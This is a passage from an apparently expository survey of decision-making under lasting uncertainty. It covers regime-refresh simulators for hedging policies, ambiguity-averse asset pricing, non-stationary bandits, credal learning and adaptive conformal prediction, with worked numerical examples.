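Mueller and colleagues describe the policy's knowledge by the filter,

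πₜ = P(Xₜ ∈ · | Y up to t),

which is the probability distribution of the current hidden value X given all observations Y so far. A simulator has *stationary ambiguity* if the filter is a strictly stationary process. This means that any run of consecutive beliefs has the same joint distribution whatever date it starts on. Along a single path, beliefs may still sharpen in calm markets and blur in turbulent ones. But across many paths, the mix of sharp and blurred beliefs is the same on day 100 as on day 10.

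The random walk above does not quite qualify, because the estimate wanders ever further from its starting point. Mueller and colleagues' sufficient condition is that the hidden parameter and the observations are jointly stationary and that the observations extend infinitely far into the past. A fixed parameter can also meet this condition, but only because the infinite past has already revealed it, leaving no uncertainty at any date. The designer therefore also needs a parameter that keeps changing.

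In most of the experiments the parameter follows what the paper calls a refresh latent model. Each day it keeps its value with probability 1 − α, and with probability α it takes a new value drawn from the same prior distribution as the first. Setting α to 0 restores the fixed parameter, while setting it to 1 gives a new value every day, so past prices carry no information about the current one. Mueller and colleagues use α = 0.01, which leaves the parameter unchanged on about 53 percent of 64-day paths. Between refreshes the simulator behaves exactly like the original model.

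When each observation depends on the previous one, the data may be non-stationary even if the parameter is stationary. In that case, Mueller and colleagues also require the influence of earlier observations to shrink, on average, by at least a fixed proportion each period.

The last step is a warm-up, because a simulation cannot have an infinite past. The simulation starts some days before trading does, and during those days the policy receives prices but cannot trade. Without the warm-up, the policy's uncertainty would start at the width of the prior and then fall, as in the last column of the table, where it gets close to 0.27 within ten observations.

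The opposite mistake is to start every path from the same hidden value. In the random-walk example, the posterior variance would then be 0 at first, 0.09 after one observation and 0.16 after two, so the policy would learn to be overconfident at the start. According to Mueller and colleagues, using the same starting value for every path is common practice with the Heston model, a standard model in which a stock's variance fluctuates over time.

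### An investor whose market turns

The paper's first example has an exact solution. An investor trades an asset daily for ten years and can buy it or sell it short. The asset has a volatility of 15 percent a year. The investor does not know its drift, or average return, and starts with a prior that has a mean of 10 percent a year and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. In one simulator, the drift is fixed on each path, and the standard deviation of the investor's belief falls to 6.4 points after five years and 4.6 after ten. In the other, the drift fluctuates around 10 percent at a rate chosen to keep that standard deviation at 20 points forever.

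Mueller and colleagues then test both investors in a market where the drift is 36 percent a year for five years and −16 percent for the next five. Their formulas imply the following average estimates, in percent a year:

| | True drift | Investor trained on a fixed drift | Investor trained on a moving drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 5 | 36 | 33 | 22 |
| End of year 10 | −16 | 10 | −2 |

After five years of falling prices, the first investor still expects a 10 percent return and still owns the asset. The second investor's average position turns negative after about 160 trading days. The first does better until the market turns, but the second accumulates much more utility over the whole ten years.

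The second investor does better because of how it estimates the drift. Its aversion to uncertainty has little effect. Each investor's position is its estimate divided by a multiple of the variance it expects for the next day's return, and daily returns are so noisy that uncertainty about the drift raises this variance by only 0.7 percent. The second investor holds less during the good years mainly because it keeps pulling its estimate back towards 10 percent. It adapts faster because the weight it gives a return halves about every 47 days.

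Planning for the worst case would not have solved the problem. A maxmin investor who considers only fixed drifts never invests if those drifts include both gains and losses. Mueller and colleagues also try minimising the largest regret, measured against an investor who knew the drift. They prove that the resulting policy must specialise to the inferred drift, and in their simulation it also fails to adapt when the market turns. A credal set therefore does not protect against change if every distribution in it holds the parameter fixed.

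### Hedging when the regime shifts

Mueller and colleagues' main experiments are three hedging problems, each lasting 64 trading days. A bank hedges an option it has sold by trading the underlying stock to offset what it may have to pay out. In the first problem, the hidden parameter is the volatility of one stock, and the contract is a straddle, which pays the distance between the final and initial prices. The second also uses a straddle, but the stock follows the Heston model and the hidden parameter is the correlation between its price and its variance. In the third, the hidden parameters are the volatilities of two stocks and the correlation between them, and the contract pays the weaker stock's gain, if any.

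Each problem has two policies, one trained with a fixed hidden parameter and one trained with refreshes, both using the same prior. Training minimises a weighted average of losses that gives the worst losses the most weight.

They first test the volatility policies without a warm-up, on paths where volatility never changes. The two baselines use the standard Black–Scholes hedging formula, one with the true volatility and the other with the prior's mean. Both trained policies perform much better than the prior-mean baseline when volatility is far from that mean, and slightly worse when it is close. The fixed-parameter policy is generally a little better than the refresh policy, as expected, since these paths match its training.

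In the stress test, the policy receives 64 days of prices generated under one parameter value, and the value changes on the day trading starts. Mueller and colleagues repeat this for many pairs of values. The table shows the pairs where each policy has its largest advantage. Risk is given as a percentage of the initial stock price, and lower is better.

| Hidden parameter | Refresh policy's best case: fixed / refresh | Fixed policy's best case: fixed / refresh |
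|---|---|---|
| Volatility | 16.42 / 14.94 | 5.42 / 5.93 |
| Price–variance correlation | 18.47 / 16.98 | 21.41 / 21.46 |
| Two volatilities and their correlation | 4.77 / 3.79 | 0.81 / 1.16 |

In each row, the refresh policy's largest gain is bigger than its largest loss. (Trading can change only part of each figure, because the rest is the contract's average payout and the simulated stocks have no drift.) The fixed-parameter policy does worst when volatility is low during the warm-up and high afterwards. The refresh policy loses some performance when volatility stays low throughout.

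To see what the policies had learned, Mueller and colleagues trained separate small networks to read an estimate of volatility from each policy's internal state. The estimate's error keeps falling along a path for the fixed-parameter policy but levels off above zero for the refresh policy. When volatility jumps from 10 to 30 percent, the refresh policy's estimate rises quickly and its range of uncertainty widens. The fixed-parameter policy's estimate moves slowly, and its range stays narrow even though the estimate is now less accurate.

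The advantage almost disappears when the test paths come from the simulators. On the refresh simulator's own paths, the refresh policy's risk in the volatility problem is 10.15 and the fixed policy's is 10.19. Large shifts are rare under the refresh law, so they contribute little to the average. A designer who fully believed that law would have little reason to prefer the refresh policy. The case for it depends on weighting sudden shifts more heavily than their probability under the law.

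α does not have to be chosen precisely. For many intermediate values, the policy nearly matches the fixed-parameter policy when volatility stays constant and has much lower risk after a shift. If α is very small, the policy behaves like the fixed-parameter one, and if it is very large, the policy performs poorly with or without a shift.

### Ten contracts on real stocks

Mueller and colleagues also test the method on the stocks that made up the S&P 100 index at the end of 2015. They fit the prior for volatility to prices from 2006 to 2015 and test the policies on prices from 2016 to 2025. The tests cover ten types of contract lasting 128 trading days, with a warm-up of 32 days. The baselines are two Black–Scholes hedges that estimate volatility from past returns, one weighting all returns equally and the other giving recent returns more weight.

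All four methods perform similarly on the four simplest contracts, though the fixed-parameter policy does slightly better. On each of the other six, the refresh policy has the lowest risk, often substantially. A second comparison uses only the tenth of the test periods in which volatility changed most. The refresh policy again does best overall, and the baseline that favours recent returns beats the fixed-parameter policy on five of the ten contracts.

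This is encouraging evidence for the refresh policy, but it is weaker than the amount of data suggests. The test periods overlap and large stocks tend to rise and fall together, so the results contain far fewer independent observations than test periods. The comparison is also with a fixed-parameter policy, whereas traders usually update their models. Retraining that policy every day on recent data would probably close part of the gap, but Mueller and colleagues found this too expensive to test.

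It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from lasting uncertainty itself. Stock volatility changes over time, so the refresh simulator models prices more realistically than one with constant volatility. A policy trained on a conventional model of changing volatility might have improved by a similar amount, but the study does not include one.

### Permanent uncertainty without a credal set

Mueller and colleagues use "ambiguity" to mean posterior variance. Their policy has one prior over the hidden parameter and is trained on a single law of change, with one value of α, so every future price has one probability distribution. They acknowledge that their training objectives treat the simulator as a compound lottery and do not distinguish ambiguity from risk. They cite Epstein and Schneider as having a similar motivation, but Epstein and Schneider's investor has no probability law for the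 part of returns that changes.

The random-walk example shows how different the two ideas are. Suppose the agent has a credal set of priors, all with variance 1 but with means from −1 to 1. After ten observations of the moving parameter, the posterior means differ by at most 0.04. If the parameter were fixed, they would still differ by up to 0.18. As with the urn whose chance of black switched by a known law, the movement reduces the influence of the priors, here faster than data alone would for a fixed parameter. The posterior variance, however, stays at 0.27 forever.

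The difference also affects choice. An agent with one prior has no preferential gap, however large its posterior variance. If it is risk-averse, it takes smaller positions as the variance grows, but it still takes one whenever its estimate differs from the price. If the investor in the earlier example instead admitted every drift from −16 to 36 percent, it would hold nothing under the maxmin rule. Under the unanimity rule with inertia, it would keep any existing position that fell within a wide range.

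The single prior is enough for many purposes. It produces a policy that discounts old data, reacts to surprises and always has a definite trade to make, which a bank needs. But it cannot represent an agent's doubt about the law that governs change.

### Aversion to not knowing the regime

An agent can have one posterior over hidden regimes and still treat its uncertainty about the regime differently from ordinary risk. Ju and Miao build a stock market model on this idea in *Ambiguity, Learning, and Asset Returns* (2009; final version in *Econometrica*, 2012). In the model, consumption grows by an average of 2.251 percent a year in a boom and shrinks by an average of 6.785 percent a year in a recession. The economy switches between the two by a known Markov rule and spends about 96 percent of the time in booms. The representative investor sees consumption but not the regime, and updates its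 probability of a boom by Bayes' rule. Because the regime keeps switching, the investor never becomes permanently sure of it.

The investor evaluates the future in two stages. It first finds the guaranteed amount it would value as much as the uncertain future under each regime. It then averages these amounts across regimes with a second utility function, which penalises differences between them. If this second function is more concave than the one for ordinary risk, the investor is averse to ambiguity. The maxmin rule is the limiting case in which this aversion is infinite and only the worse regime counts.

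In a special case of the model, this aversion has the same effect as shifting probability towards the worse regime. Suppose the investor assigns a 10 percent probability to a recession, and the future is worth 5 percent less in a recession. With the degree of aversion in Ju and Miao's main model, the investor would act as if the probability were about 14 percent.

Ju and Miao compare three versions of the investor. When the investor knows the regime, the model implies returns of 3.63 percent on a riskless asset and 4.6 percent on stocks, a gap of about 1 percentage point compared with the historical 5.75. When the investor has to infer the regime but is neutral towards ambiguity, each return changes by only 0.01 percentage points. The third investor is averse to ambiguity, and Ju and Miao choose the investor's degree of aversion and patience to match the historical averages of the riskless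 rate and the gap. The volatility of the gap is a better test of the model because they did not use it to choose those values. It is 18.26 percent in the model and 19.02 percent in the historical data.

In this model, permanent doubt about the regime has almost no effect on prices unless the investor particularly dislikes that doubt. Ju and Miao argue that the required dislike is modest. In a choice between Ellsberg-style urns with a prize worth 1 percent of the investor's wealth, their investor would give up 1.7 percent of the expected prize to avoid the ambiguous urn, while people in experiments typically give up 10 to 20 percent. But the investor's percentage shrinks in proportion to the prize. For a prize worth 0.1 percent of wealth, it would be only about 0.17 percent, so the investor would hardly show Ellsberg's preference in a laboratory.

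Hansen and Miao have since used hidden Markov states as the source of ambiguity in a continuous-time model of investors and asset prices. In all these models, the investor knows the law governing regime switches. The investor also ranks every pair of options, so it has no preferential gaps.

### Forgetting when nothing has changed

A constant weight on new data is the best response to a parameter that moves steadily, but people may also use one when the parameter is fixed, because they forget. *Asset Pricing with Fading Memory* (Nagel and Xu, 2019; published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2022) models an investor who learns about the economy's average growth rate. The true average never changes, but the investor gives recent growth extra weight, at a rate taken from data on individuals. In the 2018 draft, the investor is "otherwise Bayesian in evaluating uncertainty" and never stops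 learning.

This makes the investor's errors predictable. After a run of weak growth, the investor becomes too pessimistic and stock prices fall too far, so stocks afterwards earn a larger average return over a riskless asset. The extra return the investor expects, however, stays almost constant. Consistent with this, Nagel and Xu find that when a weighted average of past growth in payouts to shareholders is high, stock returns tend to be lower afterwards and analysts tend to forecast higher long-run earnings growth.

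Observing the investor's beliefs would not show whether its uncertainty was justified, because an updating rule that works well in a changing economy can discard useful evidence when the economy is stable.

### When the assumed law is wrong

The random-walk agent can make both kinds of error. Suppose it always assumes that the parameter's steps have variance 0.1, and so always reports a posterior variance of 0.27. Its true average squared error depends on how large the steps really are:

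| True variance of each step | Agent's average squared error | Best achievable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 0.62 |

If the parameter never moves, the agent is too cautious and never learns the parameter's value. If the steps have variance 1, the agent's error is almost five times what it believes. It could discover this by checking its forecasts, because its errors in predicting the next observation would have a variance of 3.30 rather than the 1.37 it expects.

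An agent could also estimate the variance of the steps from the data. But if it assumes that this variance is fixed, it eventually becomes certain of its value and is unprepared for a change, which is the problem that stationary ambiguity was meant to solve. If the agent lets the variance change, it has to assume a law for those changes, which could also be wrong.

The refresh policy is trained on the assumptions that refreshes occur at a constant rate, regardless of past prices, and that new values come from a prior that Mueller and colleagues fitted to ten years of data. In the simulations for the stock-market study, they also capped volatility at 100 percent, so the policy used there was never trained on anything higher. They give no general rule for choosing the prior or α. If structural breaks are unforeseeable in Frydman and colleagues' sense, the next value may not resemble any draw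 from the prior, and the policy's apparent caution extends only to changes its designer anticipated.

An agent that doubts the law can represent its doubt with a credal set. Suppose the current estimate is 0 and all earlier steps had variance 0.1, but the variance of the latest step could be anything from 0 to 1. After an observation of 2, the new estimate ranges from 0.43, if the latest step had variance 0, to 1.12, if it had variance 1. A maxmin agent with utility linear in money then offers at most 0.43 for a claim that pays the following observation. An owner who follows the unanimity rule with inertia keeps the claim at any price up to 1.12. The agent that trusts the law values it at 0.54.

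If the observation had been exactly 0, all three agents would have valued the claim at 0, so the doubt about the law affects the price only after a surprise. A Bayesian could instead put a prior over the variance of the latest step and get a single price between 0.43 and 1.12, but, as with the listed urns, past data could not confirm that prior.

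## Predictors whose data drift or shift

An agent may know a limit on how fast a source can change without knowing any law that governs the change. If the source can change only slowly, recent observations stay informative for a while, unlike draws from the refilled urns, and the agent has to decide how far back to look.

Suppose a mean moves by at most δ per period, by no known law, and each observation equals the current mean plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent estimates the current mean by averaging the last w observations, which reduces the noise to 1/√w. When the oldest of them arrived, however, the mean may have differed from its current value by about δw, so drift may have moved the average by up to that amount. The error is therefore about

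δw + 1/√w.

One more observation adds δ to the possible drift and takes about 1/(2w^(3/2)) off the noise. The two effects balance at w = (1/(2δ))^(2/3), where the error is 1.5 × (2δ)^(1/3). For δ = 0.001, the best window is about 63 periods and the error about 0.19:

| Observations averaged | Possible drift | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.316 | 0.326 |
| 63 | 0.063 | 0.126 | 0.189 |
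| 250 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.313 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 1.032 |

An agent with a million observations does no better than one with 63. To halve the error, the mean would have to move eight times more slowly. (The formula overstates the drift, because the average observation is only half as old as the oldest. With δw/2 in place of δw, the best window is 100 periods and the error 0.15.)

This limit applies to every method. Suppose the mean has either always been 0, or was 0 until 144 periods ago and has since risen by 0.001 a period to 0.144. The two histories differ only in the last 144 observations, so earlier observations cannot help tell them apart. Together, those 144 observations carry only as much information about which history is true as a single observation whose mean is either 0 or 1. Even the best test therefore picks the wrong history at least 31 percent of the time under one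 of the two histories. It follows that any estimate of the current mean must be wrong by 0.072 or more at least 31 percent of the time under one of them.

With a 100-period window, the agent faces the noise as ordinary risk but has no probabilities for the drift, which may have left the average up to 0.05 above or below the current mean. If the average is 0.50, a maxmin agent with utility linear in money offers at most 0.45 for a claim that pays the next observation. An owner who follows the unanimity rule with inertia refuses every price up to 0.55. This preferential gap of 0.10 never closes. It would be far wider if the agent averaged 10,000 observations and still admitted every path within the speed limit, because the average could then be 5 away from the current mean. Dropping old data keeps the gap small, much as discarding badly fitting processes did in Cheng's method.

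### Choosing among options that change

In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly chooses one of K options, or arms, and sees only the reward of the option it chose. A website deciding which advertisement to show faces this problem. If rewards never change, the agent can gradually stop trying options that have done badly, but if rewards do change, it has to keep trying those options in case they have improved.

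Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit the total amount of change. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each option's mean reward may move at any time, gradually or in jumps. The largest move of any option in each period, summed over T periods, may not exceed a variation budget V. They measure regret as the shortfall of the agent's total reward from what always choosing the currently best option would earn. Earlier work on adversarial rewards usually compared the agent with the best single option in hindsight, which can be a very weak benchmark. If two options pay 1 and 0 and swap halfway through, sticking with either earns only half of what was available.

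Besbes and colleagues show that the lowest regret an agent can guarantee is of order

(KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3),

apart from a factor that depends on the logarithm of K. Per period, this is (KV/T)^(1/3). Since V/T is the average speed of change, regret depends on speed through the same cube root as the error of the best window.

An example shows why no method achieves a better rate. Suppose there are two options, a million periods and a budget of 1,000, which is an average speed of 0.001. The periods are divided into 10,000 stretches of 100. In each stretch, a coin toss decides which option has a mean reward of 0.6, and the other has 0.5. Each switch uses 0.1 of the budget, so even 10,000 switches stay within it. If an agent tries each option 50 times in a stretch, its estimate of the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.1, which is as large as the difference itself. By the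 time it has a good idea which option is better, the stretch is over, and what it learned is useless for the next one. It therefore keeps losing a substantial part of the 0.1 difference per period.

This example is so hard because of the length of its stretches. Longer stretches would require a smaller gap between the options to keep it hidden, so mistakes would matter less. Shorter stretches with a larger gap would exceed the budget. The critical length is of order (T/V)^(2/3), the same power as the best window.

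Besbes and colleagues also give a policy, Rexp3, that achieves the rate. It is based on Exp3, an older method that keeps a weight for each option and raises it when the option yields a reward. Exp3 mostly chooses options in proportion to their weights but occasionally tries one at random. Rexp3 also resets all the weights at regular intervals, which would be every 112 periods in the example. In simulations with two options and a fixed budget of 3, regret grew roughly as T to the power 0.70, close to the predicted 0.67. When the budget grew with the square root of T, the estimated power was 0.92 rather than the predicted 0.83, so the simulations confirm the formula only loosely.

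Even a small total amount of change raises regret substantially. In a fixed environment, regret need only grow with √T, which is 1,000 for a million periods, ignoring constants. With a fixed budget for change, it grows with T^(2/3), which is 10,000. If the budget grows in proportion to T, so does regret, and the agent's average shortfall from the benchmark never shrinks to zero.

Wei and Srivastava (2021) later proved, in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, that three ways of forgetting old data (periodic resets, sliding windows and discounting) all achieve the best order of regret. These guarantees require the agent to know its budget. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) deals with an unknown budget, and in one of its simulations an algorithm designed for that case has much lower regret than a sliding window.

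### Change that creates no new uncertainty

A variation budget counts all change equally, including change the agent could have predicted or that doesn't affect its choice. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, count only the new uncertainty about which option is best. They assume the agent knows the probability law by which the environment changes, as in the models with a lasting posterior variance.

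Their measure is the entropy rate, H, of the sequence of best options. If that sequence is stationary, H is how uncertain an agent would be about the current best option if it knew the best option in every earlier period. Suppose there are two options and the best one switches with probability 0.01 each period. Then H is 0.01 × ln(100) + 0.99 × ln(1/0.99), or about 0.056. If the best option instead switched exactly every hundredth period, and the agent knew this, H would be zero, even though switches would be just as frequent on average.

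Min and Russo's bound applies to Thompson sampling, a widely used method that chooses each option with the probability that it is currently the best. They prove that in any period the square of its expected regret is at most 2σ²K times the information it gains about the best options, where σ measures the noise in rewards. An agent with an average regret of r per period therefore gains at least r²/(2σ²K) units of information per period. It cannot gain more than H per period in the long run, because there is no more to learn. It follows that

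r ≤ σ√(2KH).

For rewards between 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2, so the bound in the example is about 0.24 per period. If switches were a tenth as frequent, it would be about 0.09. Min and Russo also construct problems in which no algorithm beats this bound by more than a logarithmic factor.

A simulated test of two versions of a product shows the difference from a variation budget. Shocks that affect both versions equally make rewards swing quickly, while the gap between the versions' rewards changes slowly. In one run of 1,000 periods, the better version changed only five times. Making the common shocks faster or slower had little effect on the regret of any algorithm tested, although it would greatly change the variation budget.

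Min and Russo find a similar pattern in news recommendation. In a Yahoo data set, 19 to 25 articles were available at any time, and an article stayed for 17.9 hours on average. In their model with 25 places, some article is replaced about every 43 minutes, but the best article changes only about every 10 hours. The time between changes in the best article determines how long the site can use what it has learned.

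If the environment changes too quickly, trying to follow the best option is wasted effort. In that case, Min and Russo let the agent aim for a simpler target, such as a sequence that abandons an option only when it is worse than the best by more than some amount D. The agent loses at most D per period by ignoring smaller differences, but it has fewer switches to learn about. If v is the average change per period in how far options fall short of the best, the combined loss per period is of order D + √(Kv/D). The best D is of order (Kv)^(1/3), and the loss is then of the same order, so it again scales with a cube root.

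The results extend to an agent that faces ambiguity, meaning one that does not know the law of change. Min and Russo use a minimax theorem, under which the lowest worst-case regret over a set of possible sequences equals the regret of a Bayesian who holds the least favourable prior over that set. A bound that holds for every prior therefore also limits the lowest worst-case regret. For two options, when the agent knows only that the best one switches in at most 1 percent of periods, their method gives a bound of about 0.25, slightly above the 0.24 for the known law. These are upper bounds, so the actual regrets could differ by more. The argument shows that a policy that meets the bound exists, but it does not construct one.

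### A credal set from several past environments

A system may also learn in one environment and then operate in another. For example, a model trained on records from several hospitals may be used at a new one with different patients. The difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift. Here the agent can use a collection of past environments to estimate what the next might be like, rather than relying on a limit on how fast the data change.

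Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024) propose several ways to build a credal set from such a collection in *Credal Learning Theory*. In one, the agent fits a distribution to each past data set and mixes it with a small share of any distribution. The credal set contains every mixture that can be formed this way, along with their averages.

Another construction uses the highest probability that any fitted distribution gives each outcome. In their example, with three outcomes and four data sets, these highest probabilities are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. Dividing each by the largest gives upper limits of 0.5, 1 and 0.75, and the credal set contains every distribution within those limits. This set is very wide, since the second outcome may have any probability from 0 to 1.

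A third construction has the opposite problem. Caprio and colleagues set each number's lower probability to its smallest non-zero frequency in any data set, to avoid ignoring an outcome that occurred. The first data set consists of three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and the second of six 5s and two 6s. The lower probability of a 4 is therefore 1/3, although the second data set contains no 4s. With their other limits, the probability of a 4 is exactly 1/3 and that of a 5 is at most 5/12. The second data set's frequencies, 0 for a 4 and 3/4 for a 5, lie outside the set. A new environment identical to one the agent has already seen could therefore violate the assumption the method depends on.

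The assumption is that the new environment's distribution belongs to the credal set. The agent then collects observations from the new environment and picks the candidate predictor that makes the fewest errors on them. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, one of which is never wrong, and 500 observations. A standard result guarantees, with 95 percent probability, that the chosen predictor's error rate is at most (ln 1000 + ln 20)/500, or 2.0 percent. Caprio and colleagues need to count only candidates that make errors under at least one extreme distribution in the credal set, meaning a distribution that is not a mixture of others in the set. If there are 100 such candidates, the bound falls to about 1.5 percent.

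If the new environment lies outside the credal set, the agent loses the 1.5 percent guarantee but keeps the 2.0 percent one, which holds for every distribution. This loss is small because the agent has data from the new environment. The credal set affects only the guarantee, not which predictor the agent picks.

The set matters more when the agent takes the predictor to another environment without collecting new data. If that environment is also in the set, the bound on the error rate rises by the set's diameter, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two of its members give to the same event. A diameter of 0.1 raises a bound of 1.5 percent to 11.5 percent. The wide set in the example with three outcomes has a diameter of 1, so it gives no guarantee. A narrow set gives a stronger guarantee but is more likely to exclude the next environment. If that environment differs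 from the one that supplied the data by 0.4, the error rate could exceed 40 percent, and the agent could not detect this from the calculation.

Caprio and colleagues also allow the new environment to change once while the agent collects data. Their bound then applies to two predictors, one fitted to the data before the change and one to the data after it, so the agent has to know when the change happened. They point to existing tests of whether new data are compatible with a credal set, but leave it to future work to guarantee that the set contains the right distribution. Their experiments use only synthetic data.

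Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, address what a learner should aim for when it is unclear how its next environment will relate to past ones. Common methods commit in advance to one aim, such as good average or worst-case performance. Singh and colleagues let the learner stay imprecise about its aim so that it does not commit too early.

For example, predictor A might have error rates of 4 percent in one past environment and 20 percent in another, while predictor B has 14 percent in both. A then has a lower average error rate than B but a higher worst-case rate. If the new environment is a mixture of the two, A is better whenever the second makes up less than 62.5 percent of it. An agent that considers every share from 30 to 80 percent possible cannot rank the predictors under the unanimity rule, and it loses nothing by keeping both until it learns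 more about where it will use them. But if the new environment resembles neither of the old ones, the agent cannot use these error rates to judge how either predictor will perform.

### Reliable error rates without a belief about change

Conformal prediction gives a set of outcomes instead of a single forecast, such as 80 to 120 loaves for a bakery's sales tomorrow. A score measures how far each outcome is from the forecast, and the prediction set contains every outcome whose score is below a threshold. If the order of the observations carries no information, a threshold based on past scores makes the set miss the true outcome with a chosen probability, such as 10 percent. This guarantee fails when the data drift.

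In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference, which corrects the sets after every error. In the version that Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse, the threshold q changes by

η(e − α)

after each period, where α is the target error rate, η is the step size, and e is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 if it did not. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success lowers it by 0.005. The threshold therefore stays level when one prediction in ten misses.

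Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1. The threshold falls whenever it is above 1, because every prediction then succeeds, and rises whenever it is below 0, because every prediction then misses. It therefore stays near the range from 0 to 1, which keeps the number of misses close to its target. Here the difference is at most (1 + η)/η = 21, so the error rate is between 7.9 and 12.1 percent after 1,000 periods and between 9.8 and 10.2 percent after 10,000. This holds for every possible sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses. The method needs no prior, credal set or speed limit.

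However, the guarantee applies only over the long run, not to any particular period. If the threshold is 0.2 when a sudden shift raises every score to 1, the next 18 predictions will all miss. A larger step would shorten this run of misses but make the threshold fluctuate more in calm periods. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) instead changes how the prediction sets are built. It keeps the long-run guarantee because the updating rule depends only on whether each set contained the outcome.

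Prediction sets can also guide choice. In *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, Simeone (2026) considers an agent that wants the highest payoff it can secure with a given probability, such as 90 percent. He proves that the agent can secure this payoff by choosing the action with the best worst case over a suitable prediction set. If a loaf costs 1 to bake and sells for 3, a baker whose prediction set for demand runs from 80 to 120 loaves bakes 80 and makes a profit of 160 whenever demand falls in the set. This method resembles the maxmin rule, but it takes the worst case over outcomes instead of probability distributions.

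Simeone assumes that the environment stays the same. With drifting data and adaptive sets, a weaker version of his result holds. The baker still makes at least the promised profit in about 90 percent of periods over the long run, but the periods that fall short may all come together, just after a shift.

Gui and colleagues examine the downside of this protection if the data turn out not to drift. Even for a perfect predictor with a 10 percent chance of missing each outcome, the number of misses in 10,000 periods varies around 1,000 with a standard deviation of 30. Keeping the total closer to 1,000 than this requires deliberately making some sets too wide or too narrow.

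Gui and colleagues consider methods whose error rate after T periods must be within κT^(−β) of the target on every sequence, where κ is a constant and a larger β is stricter. With κ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the number of misses in 10,000 periods may differ from the target number by up to about 315, so the limit almost never matters. With β = 0.7 it may differ by only about 8, and the method has to intervene often. They count the periods in which the outcome falls in the method's set but not in that of an ideal predictor, or the reverse. Over T periods, the lowest count that a method can guarantee is of order √T for β up to 1/2, and T^β above that. Learning the distribution already leads to a count of order √T, so the guarantee on every sequence adds essentially nothing up to β = 1/2.

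A simple method achieves this by using ordinary conformal prediction unless one more miss or success would break the limit. If a miss would break it, the method outputs every possible outcome. If a success would break it, the method outputs the empty set. Adaptive conformal inference with shrinking steps has a higher cost, of order T^((1+β)/2). With β = 1/2 and 250,000 periods, that is about 11,000, compared with 500 for the simple method, ignoring constants. In simulations of that length on stable data, adaptive conformal inference accumulated cost faster than the simple method for all three values of β that Gui and colleagues tried.

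This advantage requires stable data, because ordinary conformal prediction gives old scores as much weight as new ones. Suppose that after 10,000 stable periods every score suddenly exceeds all earlier ones. The ordinary threshold, the 90th percentile of all past scores, stays in the old range until new scores make up a tenth of the record, which takes about 1,100 periods. With κ = 0.5 and β = 1/2, the method can miss about 56 times before it has to output every possible outcome about nine times in ten. The error rate stays within its limit, but the sets are useless. For example, a baker who plans for the worst case over all possible levels of demand would bake nothing. Adaptive conformal inference with η = 0.05 would adjust within about 20 periods.

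Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep prediction sets informative under drift while guaranteeing the error rate on every sequence. They cite work by Liang and co-authors, also from 2026, on independent data with unknown change points or limited total drift. Those methods detect a change and recalibrate, and they achieve nearly the best possible accuracy, but they do not guarantee a long-run error rate when those assumptions fail.

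## Learners that face an adversary within fixed limits

Adaptive conformal inference keeps its error rate on target even if an adversary chooses the data, but it guarantees nothing about reward. To guarantee reward, an agent needs some limit on what the adversary can do. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies bandit problems where such a limit exists but the agent has to discover it. Each option has its own fixed credal set of outcome distributions. In every round the agent chooses an option, and an adversary who has seen this choice and all earlier rounds picks any distribution from that option's set. The agent then observes an outcome drawn from this distribution and receives a reward that depends on the option and the outcome.

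The agent starts with a class of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every option. The agent can learn about the true sets, but it cannot learn from data what the adversary will pick next. The refilled urns also combine learnable and unlearnable features, but here the agent chooses what to sample and the administrators may be hostile. Unlike a variation budget, the limit does not restrict change over time, so the distribution may change to any other in the set from one round to the next. Kosoy mostly treats the adversary as a metaphor for whatever the agent cannot model.

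### Regret against a guaranteed value

An agent that knew the true credal sets and followed the maxmin rule would always choose the option with the highest lower expectation, V. Kosoy defines regret over N rounds as N × V minus the learner's expected total reward when the adversary does as much damage as the credal sets allow.

Suppose there are two rows of refilled urns. In one row the coin ball is black, so the chance of drawing black is always between 0.4 and 0.8. In the other it is white, so the chance is between 0.2 and 0.6. The agent does not know which row is which. Each round it chooses a row, a hostile administrator fills the next urn in that row, and the agent earns 1 if it draws a black ball. If it knew which row was which, it could guarantee expected earnings of 0.4 a round, or 4,000 over 10,000 rounds.

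A simple rule gets close to this. The agent names the left row until its total reward is 200 less than 0.4 per round would have given, then names the right row from then on. If the left row has the black coin ball, the probability that bad luck puts the total that far behind is below 0.04 percent. If the left row has the white coin ball, the agent loses about 200 before it switches and nothing on average afterwards. Its regret is therefore at most about 200. For N rounds, a limit of 2√N works equally well, so the loss per round shrinks towards zero as N grows.

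If the administrators kept the chance of black at 0.5 in every urn, the agent would never learn which row is which, but it would earn 0.5 a round, which is more than the guaranteed value. To make the agent believe that a row is the better one, the administrators have to let the agent earn at least what the better row guarantees.

Most work on adversarial bandits measures regret against the best fixed option in hindsight rather than the guaranteed value. Suppose the left row has the black coin ball and pays with probability 0.5 every round, while the right row would have paid with probability 0.6. An agent that always names the left row expects to earn 5,000. Its regret is −1,000 against the guaranteed value of 4,000, and 1,000 against the best fixed option, which would have earned 6,000 on average.

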